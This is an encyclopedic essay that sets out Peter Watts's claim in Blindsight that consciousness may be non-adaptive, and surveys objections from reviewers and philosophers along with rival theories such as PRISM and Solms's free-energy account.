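# Criticisms of Peter Watts's claim that consciousness is non-adaptive

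## What Watts claims and how he argues for it

In the science fiction novel *Blindsight* (2006), Peter Watts proposed that intelligence does not require consciousness, and that human consciousness may be a useless by-product of evolution, or even a handicap. The usual assumption is that a trait so elaborate and resource-intensive must benefit its owner. Watts (born 1958) is a marine biologist as well as an author, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter*. He argued his case in the novel's plot and dialogue, in an appendix called "Notes and References", which cites the scientific literature behind the story, and in interviews and blog posts over the next two decades. His statements are not always consistent, and he has changed his mind on some points, so their dates matter.

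### The novel and its terms

*Blindsight* is a first-contact novel. In 2082 the ship Theseus carries a small crew to the Oort cloud, the shell of icy bodies far beyond the planets, to find the source of an alien transmission. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, a member of an extinct predatory branch of humanity that scientists have brought back. The narrator, Siri Keeton, explains the specialists' work to the authorities on Earth. The crew find a vast artefact, Rorschach, and in it the scramblers, many-armed creatures that resemble brittle stars. Scramblers are not conscious and have smaller brains than humans, but they solve mathematical problems, hide their language in plain sight, travel between the stars and outthink the crew.

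Rorschach talks to the crew in fluent English and understands none of it. Watts told Knych, in *Peter Watts*, an online book-club discussion from about the summer of 2025, that he had the Chinese Room in mind. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Watts told McLaughlin (2024), in *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, that he used aliens because all humans are conscious and he needed an intelligent being that wasn't. The novel's title, *Blindsight*, is the name of a real condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. An essay at Big Think treats the condition as Watts's metaphor for the mind in general, in which the brain processes information without needing awareness, and awareness is an extra that uses energy.

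Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. Self-awareness is narrower and means a system's awareness of itself as a subject. Intelligence concerns what a system does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means.

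The remaining terms come from evolutionary biology and the philosophy of mind. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. A spandrel, such as the whiteness of bone, arose as a by-product of other traits and was not itself selected for. An epiphenomenon is caused by a process but has no effects on it or anything else, much as the whistle of a steam engine does nothing to move the train. Because it has no effects, an epiphenomenon cannot do harm, whereas a spandrel can. Watts sometimes writes as though consciousness has no effects and sometimes as though it is a hindrance, and these claims are inconsistent.

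Watts also used his terms loosely, at least in 2006, when he switched between "consciousness", "sentience" and "self-awareness" in the Notes. By 2020 he was speaking of phenomenal consciousness, and in his blog post *The Pong Imperative* (2022) he wrote of subjective experience. This looseness affects his evidence, because mirror recognition may bear on an ape's self-awareness, but an ape that fails the test can presumably still feel pain.

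What critics attack as Watts's thesis is really three claims, in rising order of strength:

1. Intelligence is possible without consciousness.
2. Consciousness has no function in humans.
3. Consciousness lowers the fitness of the humans who have it.

One can accept that unconscious intelligence is possible and still think that human consciousness is adaptive. One could also think consciousness is useless but harmless, like the colour of bone.

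### Intelligence without consciousness

The scramblers illustrate the possibility of unconscious intelligence, but they aren't evidence for it, since Watts made them up. His argument rests on the question of what consciousness is for, which he traces to a collection of natural history essays edited by Richard Dawkins. He read it as a young postdoctoral researcher and has forgotten its title. Watts recalled to Knych that Dawkins used the afterword to list the great unsolved mysteries of biology, with consciousness among the first, and to remark that one can imagine a robot made of meat that does everything people do without being aware of any of it. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Watts was chagrined that he had never wondered about this, despite being a scientist. He told McLaughlin that by 1991 or 1992 he wanted to write a book about the question but knew that it was beyond him.

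When he started writing, more than a decade later, he expected to find an answer. In an undated interview with the magazine milk, he recalled assuming that consciousness had to be good for something, or natural selection would have got rid of it. He planned to end the novel with a new account of what consciousness is for. So he took the functions that other people had proposed, along with some of his own invention, and asked whether a non-conscious system could perform each one. The answer was always yes, including for learning, social interaction, and settling conflicts between commands to the skeletal muscles, which is the function of consciousness in the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's theory, PRISM. With the deadline close and no function found, he gave up. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2020), he calls the outcome "an admission of failure". He then decided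 that the failure would affect readers more than any function he might have found, and made it the novel's punchline.

In the novel, the biologist Cunningham makes a version of the same argument. He asks a crewmate why it should matter whether a creature pulls its hand out of a flame because the flame hurts or because it follows an internal rule to withdraw above a certain temperature. Natural selection acts on what the hand does, so a sufficiently good automaton would survive as well as a feeling creature, and could pass for one in conversation.

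If yes is the right answer for every task on the list, then none of them requires consciousness, but humans may still use consciousness to perform them. Similarly, bats catch prey in the dark by echolocation, but that does not make a hawk's eyes useless. Watts acknowledged this distinction when he told milk that people might well use consciousness for some of these tasks even though the tasks do not require it, and he made the same concession to Knych in 2025. In the 2020 interview he went further and said that non-conscious agents could do every such job better, but the question as he framed it was not designed to test that.

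Watts told milk that non-conscious systems already learn, converse and prove theorems. This answer is weaker because it assumes that those systems have no experience. By 2025 he would no longer vouch for that assumption. He told Knych that nobody knows how consciousness arises, so he could not rule anything out.

### No function in humans

Watts uses things people do without awareness to move from what is possible to what is true of people. Most of the examples come in a long speech that Keeton hears, or thinks he hears, while Sarasti is attacking him. Sleepwalkers hold conversations, drive and commit crimes. By the time someone decides to move a finger, the signal is already on its way down the arm. Scientists wake up with the solution to a problem they had stopped thinking about. Pianists play worse when they attend to their fingers, and drivers reach home with no memory of the road.

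In the Notes, Watts argues in his own voice that consciousness does little beyond taking memos from a far richer unconscious, rubber-stamping them and claiming the credit. He adds that the brain uses a gatekeeper in the anterior cingulate cortex to stop the conscious self from interfering in daily business. He also thinks consciousness is unnecessary for reading other minds, since a system can track the intentions of others without reflecting on itself. Talking to Knych, he compared this arrangement to dreaming. A dreamer is aware of the dream but mostly does not steer it, and the rest of the brain does most of the work. Watts gave his vampires a permanent version of this state.

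These are cases of skilled adults doing what they have already learned to do, and an obvious objection is that they learned it consciously. The pianist, for example, spent years attending to those fingers. Watts anticipates this objection in the speech. He answers that machines learn too, so conscious learning cannot be the only kind, and he compares anyone who insists otherwise to a hunter-gatherer who denies that farming is possible. But this answer only repeats that learning *can* happen without consciousness, and leaves open whether human learning does. The comparison with farming also tends to support the objection, because hunting and gathering did feed people, even though farming could have fed them too.

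Watts qualifies his claim. He writes that his remark about memos applies "at least under routine conditions", so it may not hold for emergencies or new problems. The speech in the novel also allows consciousness a modest purpose, as "training wheels". The example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways but not both at once. According to the speech, consciousness lets the viewer settle on one reading and dismiss the other, but a better mind would see both.

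### What consciousness costs

To argue that consciousness lowers fitness, Watts has to show that it has drawbacks as well as no benefits. In the Notes, he writes that self-awareness is slower and uses more resources than unconscious processing, and that faster machinery at the base of the brain takes over in emergencies. He adds that savants' very fast calculations seem to depend more on a fragmented brain than on an integrated one. He also cites an experiment in which clever fruit flies competed less successfully for food than stupid ones, possibly because learning and memory had used up energy the flies needed for foraging.

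Watts himself sees a problem with citing the fly study, because it is about intelligence and his book separates intelligence from sentience. He replies that both use a lot of energy and that intelligence is at least sometimes worth it. But the experiment measures only the burden of learning and memory. His argument lacks a measure of the burden of consciousness itself, separate from that of the brain that produces it.

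Watts argues that consciousness is a distraction, because awareness of what is happening in one's own body draws attention away from threats and opportunities outside it. He thought this idea was new until he found that the psychologist Daniel Wegner had made a similar point in 1994. Watts illustrates it with a scene in which two captive scramblers solve mathematical problems to earn a respite from a bombardment of microwaves. Sarasti lets in oxygen, which is poisonous to them, but their performance does not change. He then drives a blade through Keeton's hand. Sarasti tells him that "an automaton could do better" because Keeton can think of nothing but the hand and misses the second attack, which burns his back.

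The demonstration is memorable, but it may show the limits of attention rather than a drawback of consciousness. A robot with a single camera trained on one attacker would also miss the other, whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness also can't distract anyone if it only registers decisions that have already been made. If experience does distract people, it must influence what they do, and that influence may sometimes be for the better.

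Watts comes closest to admitting that consciousness is necessary for something when he discusses art. Aesthetics, he writes in the Notes, seem to require some self-awareness, and their evolution may even have started sentience off. But when music makes a listener shiver, he argues, it activates the same reward circuitry that makes sex and sugar pleasant. Those pleasures evolved because they went with survival and reproduction, whereas art lets the brain get the reward without doing anything to earn it. Watts compares this with laboratory rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a lever, and pressed it until they starved. The passage ends with "Aesthetics. Sentience. Extinction." The speech in the novel describes much the same process on a larger scale. Rewards that animals once had to earn become available through introspection, the brain moves from modelling the body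 to modelling its own modelling, and the process spreads like parasitic DNA, producing only more of itself.

Watts still held this view in 2025. He told Knych that aesthetic appreciation was the only operation he had come across that did seem to require consciousness, but that a strong case could be made that it is maladaptive too, since a person lost in the glory of the universe is easy prey for a tiger. The rats that starved at a lever are weaker evidence than he suggests, because experimenters supplied the lever, and people who enjoy music generally still eat. Watts's own test question also raises a problem for him. If a non-conscious animal with the same reward circuit could starve at the same lever, then the circuit is responsible rather than consciousness.

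The last piece of evidence in the Notes is a comparison of chimpanzees and orangutans. Chimpanzees have larger brains for their size, yet they recognise themselves in mirrors only about half the time, while orangutans do so consistently. Watts suggests that sentience might be a phase that cleverer species are growing out of. He does not rely heavily on the comparison, and concedes that humans do not fit the pattern, "if it even is a pattern". In a January 2007 entry on his website's news page, *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* (2006), he admitted citing the wrong paper for the chimpanzee figure and corrected the reference.

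### How firmly Watts holds the thesis

Watts holds this claim less firmly than the novel's reputation suggests. In the Notes he observes that people assume consciousness must have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, because natural selection would otherwise have weeded it out, and he writes, "And they're probably right. I hope they are." He calls *Blindsight* a thought experiment, a game of "just suppose". He then partly retracts this by pointing out that one could have used the same argument to prove the dodo's fitness, a point his critics have challenged.

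Watts is similarly cautious in interviews. He said in 2020 that consciousness "might actually be maladaptive", and his answer to milk was "maybe". He had expected a neuroscientist to write and point out something obvious he had missed, and was surprised when neuroscientists began to raise the same possibility. In the 2022 blog post he wrote that Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who defends a free-energy account of consciousness, had not fully persuaded him but had shaken his old conviction that consciousness and the drive to survive are separate. In 2024 he reminded McLaughlin that his doctorate was on harbour seals, not consciousness.

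The conversation with Knych is the latest of these statements. Its transcript is undated, but Watts mentions a story of his that had come out a couple of months earlier, "The Twenty-One Second God", which appeared in the June issue of Lightspeed (2025). He told Knych that whether consciousness has a function is still unsettled, and that he thinks he is in the minority. Discussing the appendix, he said that the literature on consciousness is so large and varied that a novelist can find a respectable paper to support almost any premise, and that his long lists of references are there mainly to protect him from nitpickers.

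Yet in the same conversation Watts told his interviewer, who had protested that beauty must have some value, to think of himself as a tapeworm. Watts reasoned that if consciousness is a spandrel that serves no purpose, it is by definition a parasite, and its host would be better off without it. He added that he enjoys being a tapeworm and has no intention of leaving. But his reasoning doesn't follow, because an organism that takes nothing from its host is a commensal. To call consciousness a parasite, Watts would have to show that it harms its host.

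## Objections from reviewers and philosophers

### Equivocation

Critics object that Watts conflates several things under the name "consciousness". His claim that consciousness is a parasite requires it to be one thing with one set of disadvantages, but his evidence variously concerns mirror recognition, deliberate reasoning, the sense of having willed an action, and awareness of the body. A creature can have some of these without the others, so even if one is useless or harmful, the rest may not be.

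The blogger John Ohno points out in *Peter Watts and p-zombies* (2015) that the novel's vampires supposedly lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience, but visibly lack only empathy and a susceptibility to certain optical illusions. Neither is the same thing as experience. The scramblers raise a similar problem. In his review, *Blindsided by Blindsight*, the science fiction writer John C. Wright recounts that when the crew ask a captive scrambler to number the objects in its cell, it leaves itself out, and Sarasti concludes that scramblers are biological machines. The omission might show that scramblers have no concept of themselves, but they could still feel pain when exposed to microwaves.

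Watts makes the same slip in the Notes when he asks, "What's the survival value of obsessing on a sunset?" Obsessing probably has none. But obsessing means paying attention for a long time, and a bird that sees the sky redden and flies to its roost may have experienced the sunset too, with much less attention. Watts later often spoke about phenomenal consciousness, which makes his conclusion clearer but doesn't strengthen the evidence he had already gathered. The objection succeeds against much of his 2006 case for the second and third claims, but it doesn't affect the first, because one can stipulate an intelligent creature that lacks all of these things.

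People who think consciousness has a function can equivocate too. *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (Nichols and Grantham, 2000) explains that the philosopher Ned Block accused several of them of this in 1995. Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, deliberate action and speech. People with blindsight do not reach for a cup of water in the blind part of their visual field. This may be because they have no experience of the cup, or because the information never reaches the part of the mind that makes plans. Neither side can therefore use blindsight to settle what experience is for.

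### Why selection has not removed consciousness

Watts granted that natural selection would probably have removed consciousness if it used up resources and had no benefit. But he replied that dodos and Steller's sea cows, both now extinct, could have made the same argument for their own superiority a thousand years ago. Selection takes time, he argued, luck plays a role, and a species that has survived so far may still die out.

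Both animals died out soon after sailors found them, which shows that a species can do well for a long time and still lose to a newcomer. That fits a story in which humans meet scramblers, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about how long selection has had to work on a trait within a species. If Watts means the self-awareness of great apes, the trait may be recent, and selection may not have had time to remove it. If he means experience, and all vertebrates have it, as many philosophers assume, selection has had about 500 million years.

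Watts would do better to say that consciousness is a spandrel, a by-product of another trait. Selection cannot get rid of the whiteness of bone without changing what bone is made of. In the same way, consciousness might come with a useful kind of brain and persist as long as the brain's benefits outweigh the combined burden of the brain and consciousness. This would make the second claim defensible. It would also make the third hard to test, since there would be no unconscious humans to compare with conscious ones.

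Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham, both philosophers, devised a stronger argument from selection, one that does not depend on knowing what consciousness does:

1. If a biological structure is complex enough, with many parts in a regular arrangement, it is almost certainly an adaptation, even if nobody knows its function.
2. Phenomenal consciousness is complex in this way.
3. Phenomenal consciousness is therefore probably an adaptation, and so it has, or once had, effects.

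Nichols and Grantham's model for the first premise is the lateral line, a series of small organs along a fish's body connected to a nerve. Biologists judged it to be an adaptation before they knew that it senses movements in the water. Such a structure takes energy to build and should degenerate if it has no use. They cite hagfish, which burrow in mud. One genus has lost the lateral line, while another, which may spend less time in burrows, keeps a vestigial one.

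Nichols and Grantham support the second premise with cases of people with brain damage, who can lose one kind of conscious information and keep the rest. Some patients report no feeling in a hand but guess accurately about what is touching it. Others say they see only in black and white, yet can tell some colours apart. Nichols and Grantham infer that many separate channels feed into one system of consciousness, much as the organs of the lateral line feed into its nerve. They suggest that the likely function of consciousness is to combine information from different sources so that behaviour can take account of all of it.

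Chuck Stieg, in *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?*, disputes the second premise. A damaged pathway might deliver a signal too weak to become conscious, even if there is no separate system for the signal to reach. Neuropsychologists also usually look for a double dissociation before they infer separate systems, in which one patient has lost the first ability and kept the second, and another shows the reverse. Nichols and Grantham offer only single dissociations. Stieg's best point is that they are inconsistent. They accept Block's warning that these patients cannot reveal what phenomenal consciousness does, because the patients may have lost access consciousness as well, but then use the same patients to establish how phenomenal consciousness is built.

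Nichols and Grantham anticipated this objection and replied that critics would have to show that access runs on a separate system. If experience is part of the machinery of access, then it is an adaptation, and access is its function. That is a fair challenge, but their evidence concerns whatever makes information available for thought and report, which few people doubt is an adaptation. The patient cases do not show whether experience contributes to that process. Walter Veit has since made a different argument from complexity, starting from the complexity of organisms rather than that of consciousness.

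On the other side, Watts has an apparent ally in the philosopher David Rosenthal. Watts's website has carried a copy of Rosenthal's main paper on the subject, *Consciousness and its function* (2008), which argues that being conscious adds nothing significant to what a thought or desire would do anyway. Rosenthal argues that thinking is rational because of the content of thoughts and the way they cause one another, and thoughts have both whether or not they are conscious. He suggests that they become conscious as a by-product of other useful developments, some of them involving language. If so, selection need not have favoured conscious thought for its own sake.

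Rosenthal also cites experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better complex choices when they had not consciously deliberated. Watts had welcomed the same findings in his Notes. But in a 2015 blog post, *False Prophecy*, he reported that a larger study had found no significant advantage for unconscious thought, and he conceded that this left him with a weaker slogan, "Nonconscious Isn't Any Worse".

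Rosenthal claims much less than Watts does. His paper covers thoughts, desires and intentions, but not perception or sensation. He does not doubt that being awake and responsive is useful to an animal. He also denies that conscious thoughts are epiphenomena, because they have effects, but he thinks these are too small or too varied to amount to a benefit. He finds that consciously monitoring one's own reasoning tends to be slow and awkward, but he does not conclude that consciousness lowers fitness.

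Rosenthal went further in the abstract of a 2012 lecture, *Does Consciousness Have any Utility?*, writing that similar considerations apply to perceiving, sensing and feeling. But he calls a state conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, so on his view a pain can be painful without being conscious. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in the comments that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. If Harnad is right, Rosenthal has shown at most that being aware of one's feelings is useless, and the feelings themselves may still be useful. Either way, Rosenthal gives Watts some support for the second claim, mainly for thoughts and desires, and almost none for the third.

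### Replaceable does not mean useless

Watts is mistaken if he concludes from his test question that consciousness has no function. A dialysis machine can filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, but that doesn't mean kidneys have no function.

Nichols and Grantham similarly note that people who lose the use of their hands can learn to grasp with their toes, yet grasping is still what thumbs are for. They apply this to Helen, a monkey that learned to navigate by sight again after surgeons removed her visual cortex. Even if Helen had no visual experience, her recovery may show only that a brain can find another way to do what experience normally does. Ezequiel Morsella also remarks that evolution could have solved the problem that consciousness solves in his theory by other means, but did not.

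The comparison with dialysis also shows what the phrase "could do the same thing" leaves out. Patients typically spend hours at a time attached to a machine that does not make the hormones kidneys make. A substitute can pass a test on one task and still be less efficient, or fail at tasks nobody listed. Watts's first claim survives this objection, and if anything the test supports it, but his second and third claims do not follow from the test.

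Watts conceded the point to Knych, and had already conceded it ten years earlier in the comments under *False Prophecy*. A reader there asked whether anyone had ever got people to play chess or write computer code unconsciously. Watts answered that "whether or not we use consciousness for those things," it clearly isn't necessary for them in principle.

The dialysis example defeats Watts's inference, but anyone who thinks consciousness has a function still has to find it. A physiologist can watch a kidney filter blood and see what happens when it stops, whereas nobody knows how to remove a person's experience without changing the rest of the brain's activity.

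### John C. Wright's review

Wright mixes arguments about consciousness with complaints about the novel. His shortest argument is that denying awareness is self-refuting, because someone who says "I have no awareness" is not aware of what he is saying. Watts does not deny that people are conscious, though the argument may work against someone who does. Nader Elhefnawy drew the relevant distinction in Strange Horizons, in a review of *Blindsight* and Scott Bakker's novel *Neuropath*. He wrote that Bakker's theme is that consciousness is an illusion, whereas Watts's is that sentience may be irrelevant to evolution. Elhefnawy did not try to refute either idea. He admired how Watts developed the first contact. His doubts were about the Singularity, the prospect of technology making life incomprehensible, which he thought had begun to limit science fiction.

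A better argument is similar to Wright's. If consciousness had no effects, it could not be the reason people talk about it, and Watts would have written the same book even if he had never had a conscious experience. Nichols and Grantham note that most recent discussion concerns a weaker epiphenomenalism, which allows experience to affect what people report about themselves. If Watts accepts this, consciousness is no longer strictly an epiphenomenon, though it could still be a spandrel whose effects don't benefit the organism.

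Wright's second argument is about the Chinese Room. Searle wanted to show that a computer could give all the right answers without understanding them, and Watts extends the idea to aliens. Searle assumes that a set of rules could produce those answers, so the room can illustrate Watts's first claim but is not evidence for it.

Philosophers have argued over whether the Chinese room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the person inside it does not. Wright thinks both sides miss the obvious point that whoever wrote the rules understood Chinese, just as the writer of a letter, rather than the letter itself, understands what it says. On this view, some mind behind Rorschach's English must understand it.

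But rules don't need an author who understands them. Spiders build webs by elaborate rules that evolved through natural selection, and language models derive their rules from text. Wright could reply that people wrote the text, and that Rorschach likewise learned its English by listening to people. This is a reasonable account of where the meaning of its sentences comes from, but it doesn't explain the aliens' engineering, which didn't come from humans. Wright himself allows that the aliens' autopilot might have programmed itself or run on instinct. Watts could agree with that, and with Wright's point that even then the crew should have heeded its warnings, just as one should heed a sign about a dangerous dog although neither the sign nor the dog can read.

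Wright also thinks the plot undercuts the thesis. Keeton starts out detached from other people and regains his feelings after Sarasti attacks him, because Sarasti needs him to make people on Earth understand what the crew have learned. If feelings are a handicap, Wright asks, why isn't Keeton better off without them? The critic John Clute had the opposite reaction. Watts, who quoted his review in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons*, reports him as saying that the story "demonstrates [his] case". The plot can't settle whether the thesis is true, since an author can make either side win. But Wright has noticed that feeling is useful within the story, because it helps Keeton persuade others who feel. Watts could answer that a sufficiently good mimic would persuade them just as well, but that would repeat the argument from replaceability. The story also ends with the vampires wiping out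 humanity, so it hardly shows feeling winning.

The rest of the review is mostly literary criticism. Wright dislikes the characters, complains that events have no consequences, and argues that there can be no drama without free will. These objections to the book give no reason to think that consciousness is useful, which is a separate question from whether people have free will. When Wright reprinted the review two years later, he added a note calling the review "simply unfair" and the book "darkly brilliant".

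### Whether a perfect imitation would be conscious

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of zombies. One can argue in his style that a being that did everything humans do would also have to monitor its own states, remember them, report them and worry about them. On this view, being conscious is nothing more than having abilities like these, so the being would be conscious, and Watts is wrong to say that a non-conscious system could do everything humans do.

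Ohno describes consciousness as something like self-simulation and sees no need to add qualia. He also points out that no novel could be about zombies, because nobody could tell it from a novel about ordinary people. Vampires and scramblers are not zombies, since they behave differently from humans.

Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who shares much of Dennett's outlook, attacks the picture of the mind that makes zombies seem possible. In *What if consciousness has no function?* she criticises other authors, not Watts, for writing that contents "enter consciousness". Dennett called this way of thinking Cartesian materialism, in which people stop believing in a soul but still assume there is a place in the brain where things become conscious. Watts's description of consciousness as taking memos from the unconscious is open to the same criticism, because if the memos have no inner recipient,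 there is no recipient that could be useless.

Watts leans the other way. In the Notes, he mocks the neuroscientist Christof Koch for sidestepping what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why neural activity should produce any subjective awareness. Ohno had read *Blindsight* as a Dennett-style refutation of zombies, and was surprised in 2015 to hear Watts tentatively side with Chalmers in an interview.

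The disagreement matters because each position settles the answer to Watts's test question in advance. If Chalmers is right, we can at least imagine removing experience from any process without changing the behaviour, so the answer will be yes for every function anyone could propose. If Dennett is right, the answer for the whole set of human abilities is no. Either way, the test doesn't show what consciousness did for our ancestors.

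Dennett's view threatens Watts's second claim, that consciousness is non-adaptive, more than his first, that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. A follower of Dennett could accept that scramblers are intelligent but not conscious, because they don't do everything humans do. But if consciousness is a set of abilities, it affects behaviour, and selection can act on it. This objection assumes that consciousness is nothing more than those abilities, which philosophers have not settled.

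In the Big Think essay on the novel, which Freethink reprinted as *Is your mind just a parasite on your physical body?*, the writer rejects even the first claim, that intelligence can exist without consciousness. He grants that the idea has deep roots in science and philosophy, but he believes it is wrong because it treats living things as computers made of meat. He offers this as an opinion and says he could be wrong. Watts may not need the comparison with computers, since scramblers are organisms.

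### The complaint that the thesis is bleak

Some readers object less to the argument than to what it would mean for them. Wright imagines a little girl who shares her sandwich with a bullied child, and says that the act means nothing if she is only a machine made of meat. Watts answers that people have misidentified themselves. According to *Peter Watts and Consciousness*, he suggested in a Reddit Q&A after the sequel *Echopraxia* came out that we should perhaps think of ourselves as the parasite and not as the human organism it rides. He gave Knych the same answer in 2025, comparing himself to a contented tapeworm.

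This consolation is better than it sounds. A thing can be worth having even if it does nothing for reproduction, and someone who loves music has no reason to stop on learning that it never helped anybody's ancestors have children. But that would be just as true if consciousness were a harmless spandrel or an adaptation. The comparison to a tapeworm applies only to readers who identify with the conscious part alone, rather than with the whole animal, including the unconscious part that does most of the thinking.

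## Theories that give consciousness a function

Nichols and Grantham argued that consciousness probably has a function, but could only suggest what it might be. Other theorists have proposed specific functions, and Watts has written at length about two of their theories, Ezequiel Morsella's PRISM and Mark Solms's free-energy account. He admires both, but objects that the function each proposes could be performed without anyone feeling anything.

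### PRISM

Morsella published the PRISM theory (Principle of Parallel Responses Into Skeletal Muscle) in 2005, and Watts explained it in a 2009 blog post, *PRISMs, Gom Jabbars, and Consciousness*. Morsella looks for the most basic thing consciousness does. He sets aside art, science and the learning of complicated skills, because people may use consciousness for these now even if it evolved for something else.

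Morsella argues that consciousness lets an animal's separate systems influence each other when they produce conflicting urges. These systems handle different tasks, such as feeding, avoiding predators and preventing injury. Most of the time they work independently and the animal is unaware of them. But they share one set of skeletal muscles, and a hand cannot open and stay closed at once. Suppose someone is carrying a scorching plate to the dining room. The system that prevents injury produces an urge to drop it, while another, which takes account of the hungry guests and the mess on the floor, produces an urge to hold on. According to Morsella, the two can influence each other only in consciousness, where the carrier feels the burn and the wish to deliver the plate together, and a single action results.

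On Morsella's theory, awareness is necessary only when two systems send the skeletal muscles incompatible commands. Reflexes involve no such conflict. When someone snatches a hand off a hot stove, no other system is commanding the muscles to keep it there, and the hand moves before the person is aware of the heat. Perceptual illusions involve conflict but no competing actions, and the brain resolves the conflict unconsciously. A ventriloquist's voice comes from one place while the dummy's mouth moves in another, and the audience hears the dummy talk. If a film shows lips forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da" and notice no disagreement.

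People are conscious of many things that involve no such conflict, like a blue sky seen from a deckchair, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. Morsella replies that keeping consciousness on all the time is simpler than adding a mechanism to switch it on when needed. Traffic lights also keep running when there are no cars. This is reasonable, but it means that cases of consciousness without conflict cannot count against the theory. A conflict between muscle commands that people resolve without awareness could count against it, and one of Watts's readers suggested that small conflicts of this kind happen constantly.

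Other psychologists have proposed that consciousness does not contribute to ongoing action. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues acknowledge this opposition in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system* (2016), citing Hommel, and Masicampo and Baumeister, as examples. If these psychologists are right, the person with the plate experiences a struggle, but the experience does not affect the outcome. Another of Watts's readers illustrated the idea with Morsella's comparison of consciousness to a senate, suggesting that the senators might work behind closed doors while a television camera records a fraction of what they do.

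The plate and stove examples are not enough to decide between these views, because they show only that awareness accompanies conflict. Better evidence would be that people handle conflicts badly when they are unaware of them. Morsella and colleagues offer something like this when they write that in neurological disorders where actions are disconnected from consciousness, the actions often look impulsive or inappropriate, as though relevant information had not influenced them. But the damage that removed awareness may also have cut the connections that carried the information.

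The 2016 paper develops PRISM into passive frame theory. Consciousness still serves the skeletal muscles, but it acts as a frame, which is a more modest role than that of a judge. The frame is a set of contents that are present together and constrain what the muscles do next. In the paper's example, a simple mammal resting in a warm cave can see the way out but has no reason to leave until it smells smoke. It then leaves hesitantly, because it is still inclined to stay in the warmth. The smell, the warmth and the sight of the opening belong to one conscious field, and the animal's action reflects all of them. This version avoids the picture of an inner self who reads reports and gives orders, which Blackmore and Dennett attack. It also gives consciousness less to do, so it is harder to say what would go wrong if the same information were present together and nobody experienced it.

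Watts welcomed PRISM in 2009 because it was testable and replaced the usual flattering accounts of consciousness with a mundane one. He was most pleased by Morsella's admission in the 2005 paper that an automaton could conceivably integrate the systems without anything like experience, although "such a solution was not selected in our evolutionary history." Watts took this as allowing for scramblers, and it does support his first claim, that intelligence is possible without consciousness. But the same sentence contradicts his second, because it implies that evolution selected consciousness as the solution in humans.

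Watts was still conflating the two fifteen years later. He told McLaughlin that PRISM is a great model but "still not an argument for the functional utility of consciousness", since a non-conscious system could do the same work. He then compared consciousness to feathers, which began as insulation and which natural selection later adapted for flight. The comparison works against him, because feathers adapted for flight have a function.

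Morsella points out a puzzle in PRISM. If consciousness exists to produce one sensible action, it is strange that the right action can hurt so much. He imagines a creature for which running across burning sand to reach water would feel good, because running is the best thing to do. Humans are not like that, and he leaves it to evolutionary biology to explain why. Watts concluded that people are most conscious when they are in excruciating conflict with themselves. That goes beyond the theory, which allows people to be fully conscious when they are calm. But the puzzle does support a weaker version of Watts's complaint, that consciousness may be badly designed even if it is useful.

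### The free-energy account

Solms begins with feelings rather than actions in his book *The Hidden Spring*, whose argument Watts summarized in an April 2022 blog post, *The Aspirational Zombie*. To stay alive, an organism must meet needs such as food, rest and safety. It cannot attend to all of them at once, so its brain has to rank them. The organism experiences the most pressing need as a feeling. A hungry animal that notices a lion stops feeling hungry and feels afraid, although its stomach is still empty. Solms places the final weighing of needs in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. He argues that an animal with feelings is conscious, because a feeling must be felt by someone.

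On this account, consciousness adds flexibility. Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* summarises its function as helping organisms meet their needs in unpredictable environments. Breathing, for example, normally needs no conscious attention, but in a room full of smoke it does, and no reflex can find the door. Someone who feels the air getting worse in one direction and better in another can find a way out of a building they have never been in.

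The "free energy" in the theory's name comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who treats the brain as a prediction machine. It uses a model of the world to predict sensory input and corrects the model when the input is different. The theory calls this difference surprise and defines it mathematically. If the model gives an observation the probability *p*, the surprise is −log *p*. An observation that was certain has no surprise, one with a probability of a half has one bit, and one with a probability of a thousandth has about ten. The brain cannot easily calculate surprise, so according to Friston it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by changing its model to fit the world or by acting on the world to fit its model. The theory applies to bodily needs because a living body in effect predicts its own survival. A body temperature of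 37 degrees is expected, one of 33 is a surprise, and shivering or putting on a coat reduces the surprise.

In Watts's summary, consciousness arises when prediction and observation diverge. A driver on a familiar road is barely aware of driving until a child runs into the road. Learning a skill takes intense concentration, which fades as the skill becomes automatic. Watts concluded that "the brain aspires to zombiehood" because it always works to reduce its prediction errors and would have no use for consciousness if it succeeded.

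Watts presents this as a vindication of what he had long thought, but it is also a concession. In the novel, Sarasti dismisses the idea that people need consciousness to learn, arguing that machines learn without it. In 2022 Watts wrote that the link between consciousness and learning fits much of what we already know. If people are conscious while they are learning because consciousness helps them learn, then it has a function, even if they no longer need it once they have learned.

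Solms also changed Watts's mind about survival. In his first novel, *Starfish*, lawyers argue that brains grown from cultured neurons have no rights because they do not care whether they live or die. Watts had believed for decades that a conscious being need not want to survive, and that only evolution or a foolish programmer would give it that desire. He was therefore impatient with films in which a computer wakes up and fights for its life. If Solms is right, a machine would need a drive to survive before it could have feelings, and feelings before it could be conscious. Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, would never wake up without such a drive. Watts wrote in 2022 that he was not sure he believed this but did not rule it out. In his Atlantic essay *Conscious AI is the second scariest kind* (2024), he admitted that he had previously dismissed the idea, as he told McLaughlin.

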